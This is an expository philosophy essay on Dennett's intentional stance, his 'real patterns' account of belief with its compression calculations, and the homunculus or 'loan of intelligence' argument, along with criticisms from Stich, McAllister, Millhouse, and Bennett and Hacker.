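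Stich's examples of irrational desires are more mixed. Smith is allergic to chocolate and knows that it will give him a week of painful hives, but he eats a bar anyway. This is a hard case for a rule that attributes to people the desires they ought to have. Brown hates hot weather but spends his holiday in Nevada looking for a spider to add to his collection. Stich says it is implausible that Brown ought to want the spider. But Dennett's list of basic desires includes entertainment, and a spider hunt is a sensible enough form of entertainment for a spider collector.

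Stich also attacks the appeal to evolution. Suppose an animal falls ill after eating something and then avoids everything that resembles it. It may have many false beliefs about what is poisonous and survive longer because of them. Dennett could answer that "rational" just means whatever natural selection favours. But then we would need to study the animal's body, surroundings and history in detail before we could say what it ought to believe, and the intentional stance was supposed to help us when we didn't have that knowledge.

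### Whether the assumption survives

Dennett replied to Stich in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981). He had allowed for familiar mistakes in two earlier passages, both of which Stich quotes. In a footnote in *Brainstorms*, Dennett accepts that we predict lapses, as when a chess player's friend says, "He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen". He calls such predictions loose generalisations about human weakness, and expects that anyone who supported them rigorously would restate them from the design or physical stance. In "Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology", he grants that we learn a good deal about people's actual beliefs and desires from experience, but insists that this knowledge is added to a framework of norms.

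The lemonade seller example gives some support to the idea of a framework. To conclude that the boy subtracted wrongly, Stich has to assume that the boy knows the price, knows what a quarter is worth and wants to give the right change. If the boy had handed back a leaf, nobody would have concluded that he was bad at arithmetic. We notice a particular mistake because most of what the boy does makes sense.

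The footnote is also right about one kind of prediction. Knowing that the boy is bad at sums doesn't tell us how much change he will give the next customer. We could predict this better if we knew how he subtracts, and in particular which step he tends to leave out. We can reasonably count that as knowledge of his design. But we would still need to know what he believes the price is and that he means to give change, so we would be adding the design stance to the intentional stance rather than replacing it.

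These concessions weaken the rationality assumption. In 1971 Dennett held that intentional explanation could not accommodate less than optimal design. But it can if a predictor can attribute a subtraction mistake to someone and still attribute beliefs to them. Assuming perfect rationality is still a useful starting point, and something with no rationality at all would be unpredictable from this stance. Neither point implies that a person's irrational beliefs are impossible to describe.

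Dennett can't avoid the difficulty by saying that rationality is only a standard that believers ought to meet. In *Delusions and Madmen*, Smithies, Lennon and Samuels distinguish the claim that believers ought to be rational from the claim that they must in fact be rational to some extent. They assume that the norms of rationality apply to anyone who has beliefs, but argue that having beliefs doesn't require actually being rational. Yet knowing that a mouse ought to avoid cats helps us predict its behavior only if mice mostly do what they ought to do.

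Stich would drop the ideal and have us compare other people with ourselves. His account explains better than Dennett's why we find the lemonade seller easy to understand. It is less helpful to someone playing chess against a computer. If she predicts the machine's moves by asking what she would do in its place, and she often overlooks threats from bishops, she will expect it to overlook them too. She would do better to ask what the best move is, even if she can't always find it.

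## Which systems count as believers

The intentional stance works, up to a point, even on clams, plants and lightning. In *True Believers*, Dennett says that once a clam believes there is danger about, it keeps its shell shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed. Where spring storms come late, he recommends planting apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has arrived. He also reports that an electrician protecting his water pump told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a second-best path.

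Dennett calls anything an intentional system if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, and he holds that every such system is a believer in the fullest sense. He admits that some attributions of belief are metaphors and perhaps outright frauds. But he declines to separate the things that really have beliefs from those people merely find it handy to treat that way, because he thinks the task would either never end or end in an arbitrary ruling.

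That definition seems to count everything as a believer, including the lectern in the room where Dennett was speaking. We could attribute to the lectern the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire, above all, to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, so the attribution correctly predicts the lectern's behaviour.

Dennett disqualifies the lectern because attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts nothing we didn't already know. We knew the lectern would do nothing, and we picked a belief and a desire to fit. If two porters had carried it into the corridor, we could have explained that just as well by saying its belief had changed. The mouse between the cat and the cheese is different, because we could use its supposed beliefs to predict which way it would run.

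### The thermostat

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", ascribed beliefs even to thermostats. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) argued that attributing beliefs and wants to a machine is sometimes correct "if done conservatively", and sometimes necessary to express what we know about the machine's state. Someone who has the full text of a program may still be unable to see what state it is in while it runs, and simulating it may take far too long.

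John Searle once asked McCarthy what his thermostat believed. McCarthy answered that it had three beliefs: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold, and that it was just right. Searle calls McCarthy's view his all-time favourite among exaggerated claims for the computer, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints. But McCarthy did not think anyone needed to attribute beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. He thought such attributions were most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, but most useful for things whose structure we hardly know.

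Dennett accepts McCarthy's claim that a thermostat has beliefs, but then withdraws most of it. A thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different parts. At most, we can say it believes that some A is too F or too G, and that if it wants A to be more F it should do K. Searle's joke works because "it's too hot in here" is a thought about heat and a room, and Dennett agrees that the simple thermostat has no thoughts that specific.

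Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can pick out shivering people in the room, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. He also gives it enough knowledge of geography to conclude that it is probably in a cold place if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. The improved thermostat also chooses the boiler's fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping.

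Each improvement makes the device harder to use for anything else. Moving the simple thermostat to a water tank requires changing only a couple of connections, but the improved one would be useless there because it would have no shivering people to look at and no fuel to buy. Its internal states have to fit so many facts about rooms, weather and boilers that in practice only one reading of A, F and G makes sense of them. Dennett borrows McCarthy's comparison to coded messages, in which a short message may have two unrelated decipherings but a long one almost never does.

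Even the improved thermostat's beliefs are about a particular boiler only because it is attached to that boiler. Dennett thinks the same is true of people, and he uses Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth to show why. Twin Earth is a copy of Earth except for differences you can't detect, such as the chemical make-up of what people there call water. If someone swapped you with your double, you would never know, just as a thermostat can't detect whether it is controlling a room or a tank. But you would notice a move to any world that wasn't a near-perfect copy of yours, whereas almost anything will fool a thermostat.

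Dennett concludes that there is "no magic moment" at which a control device turns into something that really represents the world. He also warns that the difference in degree is so great that understanding the inside of a thermostat tells us very little about the inside of a person. His claim that thermostats are believers is therefore less dramatic than it sounds, because the beliefs he attributes to them have hardly any of the content people usually associate with belief.

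### Whether belief depends on the observer

An engineer who understands a thermostat can predict its behavior without mentioning beliefs. Attributing beliefs to it helps her as little as attributing them to a lectern, though it may help someone who knows nothing about the mechanism. So the thermostat seems to be a believer for one observer and not for another.

In 1971 Dennett accepted something close to this. He held that a thing was an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. This is harmless for a chess computer, which its opponent and its repairman can treat in different ways. It is much stranger for people, because a person would stop being a believer whenever an observer was clever enough to predict their behaviour without attributing beliefs to them.

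By 1981 Dennett found this reading intolerable. He admitted that his earlier presentation had sometimes invited it, and set out to discourage it. He argued that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work if they did is "perfectly objective".

The intentional stance can work well without predicting exactly what someone will do. We can't use it to predict every trade a stockbroker will make, but we may be able to predict that he won't buy utilities today. In chess, it usually narrows a great many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. Dennett also imagines the US secretary of state announcing that he is a paid KGB agent. We can predict that the president would confer with the cabinet and relieve the secretary of his duties, that reporters would write about it, and that readers would send letters about the editorials. These predictions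 aren't daring, but we couldn't make them with any practical extension of physics or biology.

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested testing this claim with imaginary Martians who are so good at physics that they can predict everything people do from the movements of particles. They can predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones days in advance without knowing that anyone buys or sells. They would not need to attribute beliefs to us to predict what we do, just as engineers don't need to attribute beliefs to thermostats, and it seems to follow that from their point of view we have no beliefs.

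Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern unless they saw that different physical events can be interchangeable. They might predict the exact motions of a broker's fingers and vocal cords as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But he could have dialled with another finger or used other words, and somebody else could have placed the order, with the same effect on the market.

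The Martians can calculate what would have happened with a different finger, or with any other variation. But the list of variations would have no end, and its items have no useful physical description in common. To say what they share, the Martians would have to say that each is a way of ordering 500 shares. So they can make every particular prediction but lack the generalisation, which is true whether or not they need it.

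In Dennett's other version of the story, a Martian and a human compete to predict events. The human overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone, asking her husband to pick up a bottle of wine before he comes home with his boss within the hour. The human predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but has to calculate every junction on the route, including one where the driver brakes to avoid a collision, so the human's success looks like magic to him.

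Dennett points out a flaw in this story himself. A Martian who competes with someone is already treating that person as having beliefs and wanting to win. He concludes that intelligent beings can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and each other. A member of his audience in Oxford also objected that the Martian could have included the human in his physics and foreseen the human's prediction. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that someone with so little information had got it right.

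### Mild realism

Dennett tries to combine two views that most philosophers regarded as rivals. On a strongly realist view, having a belief is like having a virus. It is a fact about what is inside a person, and an outside observer can only make a good guess at it. According to interpretationism, having a belief means being a good subject for interpretation in terms of beliefs. Dennett compares this to judging whether someone has style or talent. He holds that belief is objective but can be detected only by using the intentional stance and confirmed only by how well the stance works.

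Dennett's view differs from strong realism in cases where the intentional stance starts to fail. Suppose a man seems to be deceiving himself about his health, and no set of beliefs makes good sense of everything he says and does. A strong realist would say that he has some definite belief about his health which the stance can't reveal. Dennett says there may be no fact about exactly what the man believes, although it is still an objective fact that the stance fails in his case. Dennett calls this view a milder sort of realism.

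Ten years later, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tried to show that this position did more than dodge the question. He had often compared beliefs with centres of gravity, which are points that nobody can touch or weigh. Two critics disagreed about what centres of gravity are. Peter Smith called them useful fictions, and Fred Dretske said they were real. Dennett thinks it matters more that some abstract objects are useful. "Dennett's lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, is also an abstract object, but it has no use in science.

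### Stripes and noise

Dennett printed six frames of dots. For each frame, his program printed ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black bars. It then changed some of the dots at random to add noise. The bars are obvious in some frames, but nobody can see them in frame F.

To decide whether the bars are really there, Dennett asks how much information it would take to send someone an exact copy of the frame. The crudest method is to state whether each dot is black or white, which takes 900 bits. This "bit map" works for any frame, however disorderly. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series itself. Dennett therefore says that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

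Suppose the receiver already knows about the stripes, and the noise has flipped 1% of the dots. The sender then only has to identify the flipped dots. In an efficient code, an event with probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits. The nine flipped dots therefore need about 60 bits (about 6.64 each), and the 891 unflipped dots need about 13 (about 0.0145 each). The total is about 73 bits instead of 900.

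If the noise has flipped 25% of the dots, each flipped dot takes 2 bits to encode and each unflipped one about 0.415. The 225 exceptions therefore take 450 bits and the rest about 280, for a total of roughly 730. There is still a pattern, but it saves far fewer bits. The same calculation works for the other noise levels, which appear in notes on the essay for an anthology edited by Bedau and Humphreys.

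| Dots flipped | Frame | Bits needed if the stripes are known |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | D | about 73 |
| 10% | B | about 422 |
| 25% | A and C | about 730 |
| 33% | E | about 823 |
| 50% | F | 900 |

A short instruction for printing the stripes adds a few bits to each of these totals. For frame F, that makes the description slightly longer than the bit map, which is why Dennett denies that there is any pattern left in it. The length of a description also depends on the code. Dennett describes frame D as stripes with a list of exceptions that identifies each wrong dot by its number. Picking out one dot among 900 takes ten bits, so the list takes about 90 bits for frame D, but it would take 2,250 for frame A, far more than the bit map.

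Calling the frames A to F and sending a single letter works only for those six frames. A general system would need a name for every possible frame of 900 dots, and most of those names would be about as long as the bit map.

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, uses a smaller example to compare rules by adding the length of each rule to the length of its errors. He takes the string 0110111001101110 and counts one bit for every digit that a rule gets wrong. "Repeat 01 eight times" needs 2 bits for the rule and 10 for its errors, a total of 12. "Repeat 01101111 twice" needs 8 and 2, a total of 10, and copying out the string needs 16. The second rule is the best of these three, but the string is 01101110 written twice, so a better rule needs only 8 bits and makes no errors. That rule would describe the string just as well if nobody had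 noticed it, which is what Dennett means when he says that patterns can exist before anyone finds them.

### The Game of Life

Dots on a page don't do anything, so Dennett turns to an example closer to behaviour, the mathematician John Horton Conway's Game of Life. It takes place on a grid of cells, each on or off, and time moves in ticks. If exactly two of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is at the next tick. If exactly three are on, it will be on. Otherwise it will be off.

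That rule is the entire physics of the Life world, and anyone who applies it carefully can predict the next state perfectly. But observers soon start to talk about patterns of cells. A "glider" is a group of five cells that changes shape and reappears a little further along the diagonal four ticks later. An "eater" can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Gliders move even though the individual cells stay in place. Predicting where a glider will go is much quicker than working out every cell, but slightly risky, because stray debris may hit the glider on the way.

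In principle, someone could build a general-purpose computer out of gliders and eaters and program it to play chess against itself. According to Dennett, William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take about ten trillion cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across. A person who knew how the machine represented its moves could work out White's best move and predict that the gliders representing it would appear, without calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

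The Life example is a better reply to Nozick than the story about Mrs Gardner. Like the Martians, the observer of a Life world knows all the physics, and nothing is hidden from her. She can still see the chess-playing pattern, and its existence does not depend on her being ignorant of anything.

### Two interpretations of Ella

Several patterns can be present in the same data. Jones bets on the next dot by assuming stripes, and expects to lose a third of his bets. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so his rule is more complicated and he loses only 5% of the time. Brown may say his pattern is more real, but Dennett lets Jones answer that his own method is easier, that it lets him place more bets, and that he is getting just as rich. Engineers use Newton's mechanics for the same reason, even though Einstein's is more accurate.

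Dennett then has Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella. They mostly agree about what she believes and wants, but sometimes they make different predictions. Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Brown seems to have understood her better, although Jones expected some failures and may have been right on other occasions when Brown was wrong, such as whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett says that if both have equally good records over the long run, and neither can learn from his mistakes, there may be no further fact about which of them described Ella's real beliefs.

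Donald Davidson also thought that more than one interpretation of a person could be right, and he compared choosing between them to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett thinks this comparison makes the choice look too harmless, since the two scales express the same temperature in different units, while Brown and Jones disagree about whether someone will live.

Dennett may have chosen the wrong event for this uncomfortable example, because a suicide is not comparable to one wrong dot among 900. Most of us would say that an interpretation that missed it had missed something about what Ella wanted, however well it predicted her dinner orders. Dennett could answer that this reflects how much we care about the outcome. It does, but his own account allows people to choose between patterns according to how dangerous the errors are. That gives us a good reason to prefer Brown's pattern,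 though it doesn't prove that Jones's was never there.

Dennett does not think that every interpretation is acceptable. Someone could insist that Ella thought the bullets were foil-wrapped chocolates, and then invent another odd belief to explain that one. He thinks such a defence becomes self-refuting as the excuses pile up.

### Too weak for Fodor, too generous for Churchland

In Dennett's account, the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain, written in an inner "language of thought". The beliefs we attribute to each other would then be a blurred view of these orderly structures, just as the noisy frames were a blurred view of a program that printed perfect stripes. By this standard Dennett's test is too weak, because a system can pass it on its behaviour alone, whether or not anything in its head corresponds to the beliefs.

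In 1981 Dennett expected some loose version of the language of thought to prove correct, because a finite brain can learn new behaviours almost without limit and language was the only known system of representation with that sort of power. But he thought this argument amounted to asking "what else could it be?" The success of the intentional stance shows that there is a pattern in what people do, but it does not settle whether a matching pattern in the brain produces it.

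He illustrates this with a second set of frames. This time he started with black dots scattered thickly around five positions and thinning out between them, so there were no edges. He then repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical line and made them all match the majority. Fairly sharp bars emerged, although no rule for printing bars had produced them. Dennett and Paul Churchland suggest that something similar happens with beliefs. Brain activity is complicated and has no sharp boundaries, and people make it look definite by putting it into words. The waiter who asks how many baked beans the customer wants makes the customer's desire look definite in the same way.

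A pattern of this kind can still have effects. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York will come to believe that lunch is free. The sign's typeface matters much less. Something in each person's head must surely make them go in, as Fodor can reply, but it needn't be a sentence. Fodor's objection is stronger when two systems behave alike for very different reasons, as a person and a giant lookup table or a puppet might.

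Churchland agreed with Dennett that everyday talk of belief predicts behaviour remarkably well. But he expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people would give up such talk, except perhaps in daily life. On his view, Dennett's test is too generous, because even a bad theory can describe the data more efficiently than the bit map. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, put the Earth at the centre and still predicted the positions of the planets fairly well.

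Dennett replies that a more accurate description may be too unwieldy to use. Neuroscience will no doubt explain some of what the intentional stance treats as noise, but a description of every neuron would be close to a bit map of the person. He would bet against a general-purpose replacement. This is a good argument that people will go on talking about beliefs, but a weaker argument that beliefs are real, since Ptolemy's system might also be convenient for some purposes. Dennett's better defence is that he claims only that the regularities in behaviour are real. The regularities that Ptolemy described in the night sky were also real, even though his machinery was not.

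On Dennett's account, Richard Rorty took the opposite view, that the pattern existed only in the observer's mind and that people might be encouraging each other to see their predictions as successful. Dennett answers that astrologers encourage each other too, but that while people have got rich by selling astrology, nobody ever has by betting on it.

### How many patterns are real

Philosophers of science have since applied Dennett's criterion to much more than belief. In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Wallace (2024) uses it to ask how physics can describe the same matter as particles and as a continuous substance, and concludes that real patterns provide only part of the answer. In 2026 MIT Press published a volume of essays on the idea. Dennett had planned to respond to each chapter but died before he could, according to the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and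 Nature* (2026).

In the chapter *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) argues that the criterion can't separate real patterns from bogus ones, because one can split any set of data into any pattern one likes plus a remainder. Oceanographers do this with the height of the sea. One pattern is the bulge at the equator, which they explain by the Earth's rotation. Another, caused by variations in gravity, makes the sea around Iceland some 150 metres higher than around Sri Lanka. Variation that is noise for one purpose is evidence for another. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, they all are.

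McAllister argues that compression does not help distinguish real patterns from bogus ones, because it depends on the noise as well as the pattern. With enough noise, a bogus pattern may compress the data better than the one a real cause produced. Dennett's frame F is nearly such a case, since the program did print stripes but they are no longer visible. Dennett, though, was willing to say that the pattern had gone. McAllister is asking what caused the data, while Dennett is asking what description would help someone predict or transmit it, and a cause can be present without helping with either.

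McAllister also rejects successful prediction as a test, arguing that any limit on how many errors to allow would be arbitrary. That is true of a limit such as 10%. But Dennett requires only that the predictions do better than chance. That limit isn't arbitrary, since a rule for predicting black and white dots that is wrong half the time is no better than tossing a coin.

A different complaint is that compression alone doesn't exclude the lectern, whose behaviour is about as compressible as behaviour can be. In 2007 James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter definition, roughly that a pattern is real only if it supports predictions that one couldn't get from a more economical real pattern. "It stays where it is" predicts everything that the lectern's beliefs predict, and is shorter, so the beliefs don't count as a real pattern. Statistical tests of agency rely on a similar comparison.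 McAllister objects that this definition allows only one real pattern in each set of data, with no reason given for thinking that there is only one. If he is right that it allows only one, the definition would also force a choice between Brown and Jones.

Tyler Millhouse proposed another repair in "Really Real Patterns" (2021). He argues that Dennett overlooks the interpretation needed to find a pattern in a system. According to the Santa Fe Institute's account of his proposal, the more complex the interpretation required, the less real the pattern is likely to be. His example of a bogus pattern comes from researchers who put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and found a signal that correlated with taking another's social perspective. They wanted to warn neuroscientists against reading too much into brain scans.

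Given enough cells flickering at random in the Game of Life, someone could find a game of chess in them by declaring that one arrangement means one move and another means the next. But he would have to write a new codebook entry for every move, so the codebook, not the cells, would contain the game. The codebook for a working chess computer can be short, and it also works for games that nobody has played yet.

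Millhouse's test therefore identifies cases where the interpreter supplies the pattern. It is less useful for the lectern, because reading standing still as wanting to stand still takes very little interpretation. There we still need Dennett's original objection that we learn nothing new from the attribution. The test may not settle the argument about Ella either, since Brown's and Jones's interpretations could be equally simple.

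## The loan of intelligence

Finding a real pattern in Ella's behaviour may let someone predict that she will order lobster, but it doesn't explain how her brain produces that behaviour. In the 1971 article, Dennett wanted psychology to explain a person's intelligence by their design, and that design by natural selection. A theory that explains behaviour only by beliefs and desires leaves some intelligence unexplained.

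Theorists who describe what happens inside the head can leave the same gap without noticing. Suppose one proposes that when Ava reaches for a cup, her visual system sends a message about where the cup is, and a planning area then sends her arm a command to pick it up. According to Dennett, this theorist has taken out a loan of intelligence. A message has no effect unless something can read it, and a command needs something to issue it and something to carry it out. The theorist has not explained how these readers and commanders work, although their abilities are most of what needs explaining.

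The theory contains what Dennett calls "unanalyzed man-analogues" until the theorist repays the loan by explaining these readers and commanders in terms of parts that understand nothing. Until then, the theorist has only postponed explaining what makes anything intelligent.

### The argument and the regress

Dennett's argument takes up a single paragraph. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. A theory tries to explain how a person or animal acts intelligently, and describes some event inside it as a signal, message or command.
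2. An event can work as a message only if something reads it, and as a command only if something issues it and something carries it out.
3. Reading, issuing and carrying out take some intelligence.
4. The theory does not explain that intelligence.
5. So the theory has not finished explaining the intelligence it started with.

Any further messages inside the reader would need a reader too. If every reader must be as intelligent as the whole person, the series never ends, and a theorist who stops at any point leaves a whole person's intelligence unexplained. The regress depends on that assumption, and a theory makes progress if its reader needs less intelligence than the person. This is why Dennett hoped to repay loans of intelligence by decomposing a system into simpler parts.

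Gilbert Ryle, who supervised Dennett's doctorate at Oxford, had used a similar regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) to attack the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then following it. On that view, a chess player goes over some maxims before she moves. But she can do this well or badly, since she has to pick maxims that suit the position. If picking them intelligently meant consulting further maxims, she would never make a move. Ryle used the regress to reject the inner planner, whereas Dennett lets the theorist assume one temporarily, provided that the theorist eventually explains its intelligence.

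Anthony Kenny published "The Homunculus Fallacy" in the same year as Dennett's article. Kenny warned against applying words for human beings to things that aren't enough like human beings (Balderas Rosas, 2014, *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*). The crudest case is a little man in the head. Kenny recalled that Descartes told his readers not to imagine another pair of eyes inside the brain looking at the images from the retina, but Descartes then suggested that the soul might look at them.

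A message's reader does not always need to understand it. A motor nerve "commands" a muscle to contract, and the muscle "obeys" because a chemical from the nerve sets off the contraction. Biologists can describe this without assuming any understanding, so the loan is tiny and they have already repaid it. The command "Pick up the cup" involves a much bigger loan, because whatever receives it has to work out which muscles to use and what to do differently if the cup is full of hot tea.

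### How to find a loan

Dennett thought that a theory's vocabulary would show where it had borrowed intelligence. Suppose a theorist says that a brain area is reporting a snake on the path, when there is only a garden hose. The report is false, but a voltage in the brain can't be false, or be about a snake that isn't there, unless something takes it as a report. The theorist's sentence also passes one of Chisholm's tests for the intentional, because it can be true whether or not there is a snake. Dennett concluded that wherever a theory relies on sentences with these logical marks, "there a little man is concealed".

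If philosophers could define the marks of intentional vocabulary exactly, they would have what Dennett calls a medium of exchange for comparing theories of behaviour. They could use the same test to find the loan in a theory that relies on signal-readers and in one that relies on egos and superegos. He admitted that nobody had yet finished the definition. The available tests also give false positives, since statements of natural law resist substitution of co-referring terms even though they don't presuppose a little man. Intentional vocabulary is therefore a good reason to look for a loan, but it doesn't prove there is one.

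Some of this vocabulary is only a figure of speech. The electrician who said that lightning wants the best way to ground could have given the same advice in terms of electrical resistance. But an explanation that relies on a loan of intelligence fails if we take away the ability the theorist has assumed.

The well-known model of working memory that Baddeley and Hitch proposed in 1974 has a loan of this kind. As the cognitive science encyclopedia OECS describes it, one component stores and rehearses speech-like sounds, and another handles visual and spatial information. A third, the "central executive", coordinates the other two and separates relevant information from irrelevant. Baddeley and Hitch could have replaced the figurative word "executive" and called it component C, but they would still have had to explain how it identifies what is relevant, and that ability is a large part of what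 we mean by intelligence.

### A thousand mathematicians

The intentional stance involves the largest loan because it assumes that the whole system is rational. Dennett therefore calls intentional theory "vacuous as psychology", but he thinks it can still predict behaviour. For example, he would bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians how much seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five, allowing for a few who mishear the question, are being difficult or make a slip of the tongue.

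This prediction is easy to test and would almost certainly come true, but we would learn hardly anything about how mathematicians think, because one might remember the answer from school and another might halve seventy. To make the prediction, we need only assume that they can get the answer right and want to. Dennett expects it to hold just as well for any Martians we could talk to, whatever they have instead of brains.

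Dennett contrasts treating something as an intentional system with identifying a piece of copper. Once we know that something is copper, we can use everything scientists have discovered about copper. Treating something as an intentional system only lets us work out what it would be sensible for it to do. If it then does the sensible thing, that is no evidence for or against any particular account of how it works inside.

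The wrong answers might teach a psychologist more. If forty of the mathematicians said thirty, which is six times five, she might suspect that people look up the answer in a memorised table and sometimes pick the entry next to it. Mistakes like that, or like the lemonade seller's, are evidence about a person's design because we would not predict them from rationality alone.

Subjects other than psychology can assume rationality without explaining it. Dennett sees nothing wrong with game theorists doing so, because they work out what players ought to do and don't claim to be doing psychology. Economists also assume that people are fairly good at looking after their own interests in a market, and can leave it to psychologists to explain how people manage it.

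### Skinner's and Quine's refusal to borrow

Skinner and Quine wanted no intentional vocabulary at any level of a theory. Dennett compares them to flinty New England conservatives who reject deficit spending. Quine mostly feared that theorists could never repay the loans, while Skinner thought what they borrowed was worthless.

Dennett replies that Skinner, too, relied on loans of intelligence. In Dennett's example, a mathematician is strapped into a Skinner box so that he can move only his head. He faces a card that reads "How much is seven times five?" and two buttons, marked 35 and 34. He gets a few quick shocks through the soles of his feet, then hears "Answer now!" Dennett predicts that mathematicians will usually press 35 with their foreheads, even without training. The prediction is only about a sound and a movement, but we would never have made it without assuming that the man can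 read and multiply, and that he would like the shocks to stop. The box makes his movement predictable by leaving him only one way to act on what he believes.

Dennett then imagines a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food. If the experimenter moves the bar an inch further away, a law connecting stimuli with bodily movements would predict that the mouse takes four steps and jabs its nose into empty air. Dennett finds this prediction absurd and expects the mouse to take a fifth step.

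A behaviourist could say that the mouse has learned to produce an effect, getting the bar down, rather than a series of movements. Dennett has an example for this version too, in which an experimenter rewards a man for pressing the button under the longer of two pictured objects, such as pencils or cigars. The man is then shown the Müller-Lyer illusion, where arrowheads on the ends of two lines make one look longer than the other. If he has learned to choose whichever is actually longer, the illusion shouldn't fool him. But it will, because he can only choose the line that looks longer to him.

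Behaviourists could still explain both cases. During training, the longer picture always looked longer too, so the man may have learned to respond to some visual feature that usually goes with length and that the arrowheads disturb. The sight of the bar might prompt each of the mouse's steps separately. But they would have to work out these explanations case by case, while "he'll pick the one he thinks is longer" gives the right prediction immediately.

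The examples also pose some problems for Dennett. The prediction about the man in the box contains no intentional words but still depends on an intentional assumption, so we can't find every loan by checking a theory's vocabulary. The examples don't resolve Quine's worry about repayment either, since only a loan that someone had actually repaid would do so convincingly.

Dennett shared some of Skinner's ideas about what a finished explanation should look like. Dennett (1974) holds that behaviourist principles, like Darwin's, are attractive because they don't beg the question. Natural selection doesn't rely on meaning or purpose to explain why organisms seem to be full of purposes.

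### Bennett and Hacker's objection

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think that this kind of borrowing produces nonsense. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they accuse neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy", named after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Schaal (2005), in *Naming Our Concerns about Neuroscience*, describes the fallacy as the tendency to apply psychological concepts to the brain when they make sense only for whole animals. Dennett and Searle replied to the book at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in New York, held in 2005 according to Sage's *Neuroscience and Philosophy*.

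Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, point out that an aeroplane flies but its engines don't, even though flying is an entirely mechanical process. In the same way, the student, not her brain, wakes up and notices what the lecturer is talking about. They make an exception for sensations, since a leg can hurt.

Bennett and Hacker's main argument rests on how we can tell that someone believes something. A child who sees the cat run under the sofa can go and look for it, and look puzzled if it has gone. No part of her brain can do any of this, so they conclude that it makes no sense to say that a part of her brain believes the cat is there, even in a rudimentary way.

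Dennett agreed that no part of a brain has fully fledged beliefs. But in a passage that OECS quotes, he called it a surprising empirical fact that parts of our brains do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing". He thought the similarity justified stretching the ordinary words. A young child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor without knowing much about doctors, and part of a brain can sort of believe that there is an open door a few feet ahead.

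Bennett and Hacker make fun of Dennett's use of "sort of". They ask whether sort of believing something gives part of the brain a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action. They also joke that brains are sort of oceans, because both are grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them.

This joke leaves out the reason for borrowing the word "believe", which is to make predictions about the brain. Nobody can predict much about a brain from its likeness to an ocean. But if part of the brain keeps track of open doors, damage to it might make someone walk into door frames they can see clearly, and a neurologist could look for such patients. Bennett and Hacker could answer that this would only tell us what that part of the brain does, and that "believes" adds nothing.

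Dennett can accept most of that. Balderas Rosas defends him by treating these words as technical terms that assign a function to part of the brain, and that researchers can discard once they understand how that part works. Dennett should be more careful about the striking likeness. If part of the brain really made decisions as a person does, finding it would not repay any of the loan. The part has to be able to do less than the person, which "sort of" expresses rather casually.

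Dennett and his critics Bennett and Hacker are closest in their views about maps. Patterns of activity in the visual cortex correspond to parts of the visual field, and Dennett says that the brain uses these patterns as maps. Bennett and Hacker object that someone has to read a map, and that brains have no eyes and can't read. Dennett had made much the same point about messages in 1971. Bennett and Hacker think this is a reason to stop talking about maps in the brain, while Dennett would look for whatever uses the pattern and ask how it works.

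Bennett and Hacker make a similar complaint about research on people who have had surgery to disconnect their brain hemispheres. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga explained these patients' odd behaviour by saying that one hemisphere doesn't know what the other can see. Bennett and Hacker think this only redescribes the behaviour in misleading terms and hides the lack of an explanation. They are right that it doesn't explain what it is for a hemisphere to know something. But it is still informative, because it suggests that the odd behaviour should stop if both hemispheres see the picture used in the experiment.

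### Why Dennett recommends borrowing

Dennett calls borrowing "our most promising tactic" for finding out how a system works inside. Provisional talk of messages is useful because it lets researchers specify what the mechanism they are looking for has to do. If an engineer traced the wiring of a chess computer without suspecting that any of the signals concerned the queen, she would hardly know what to look for.

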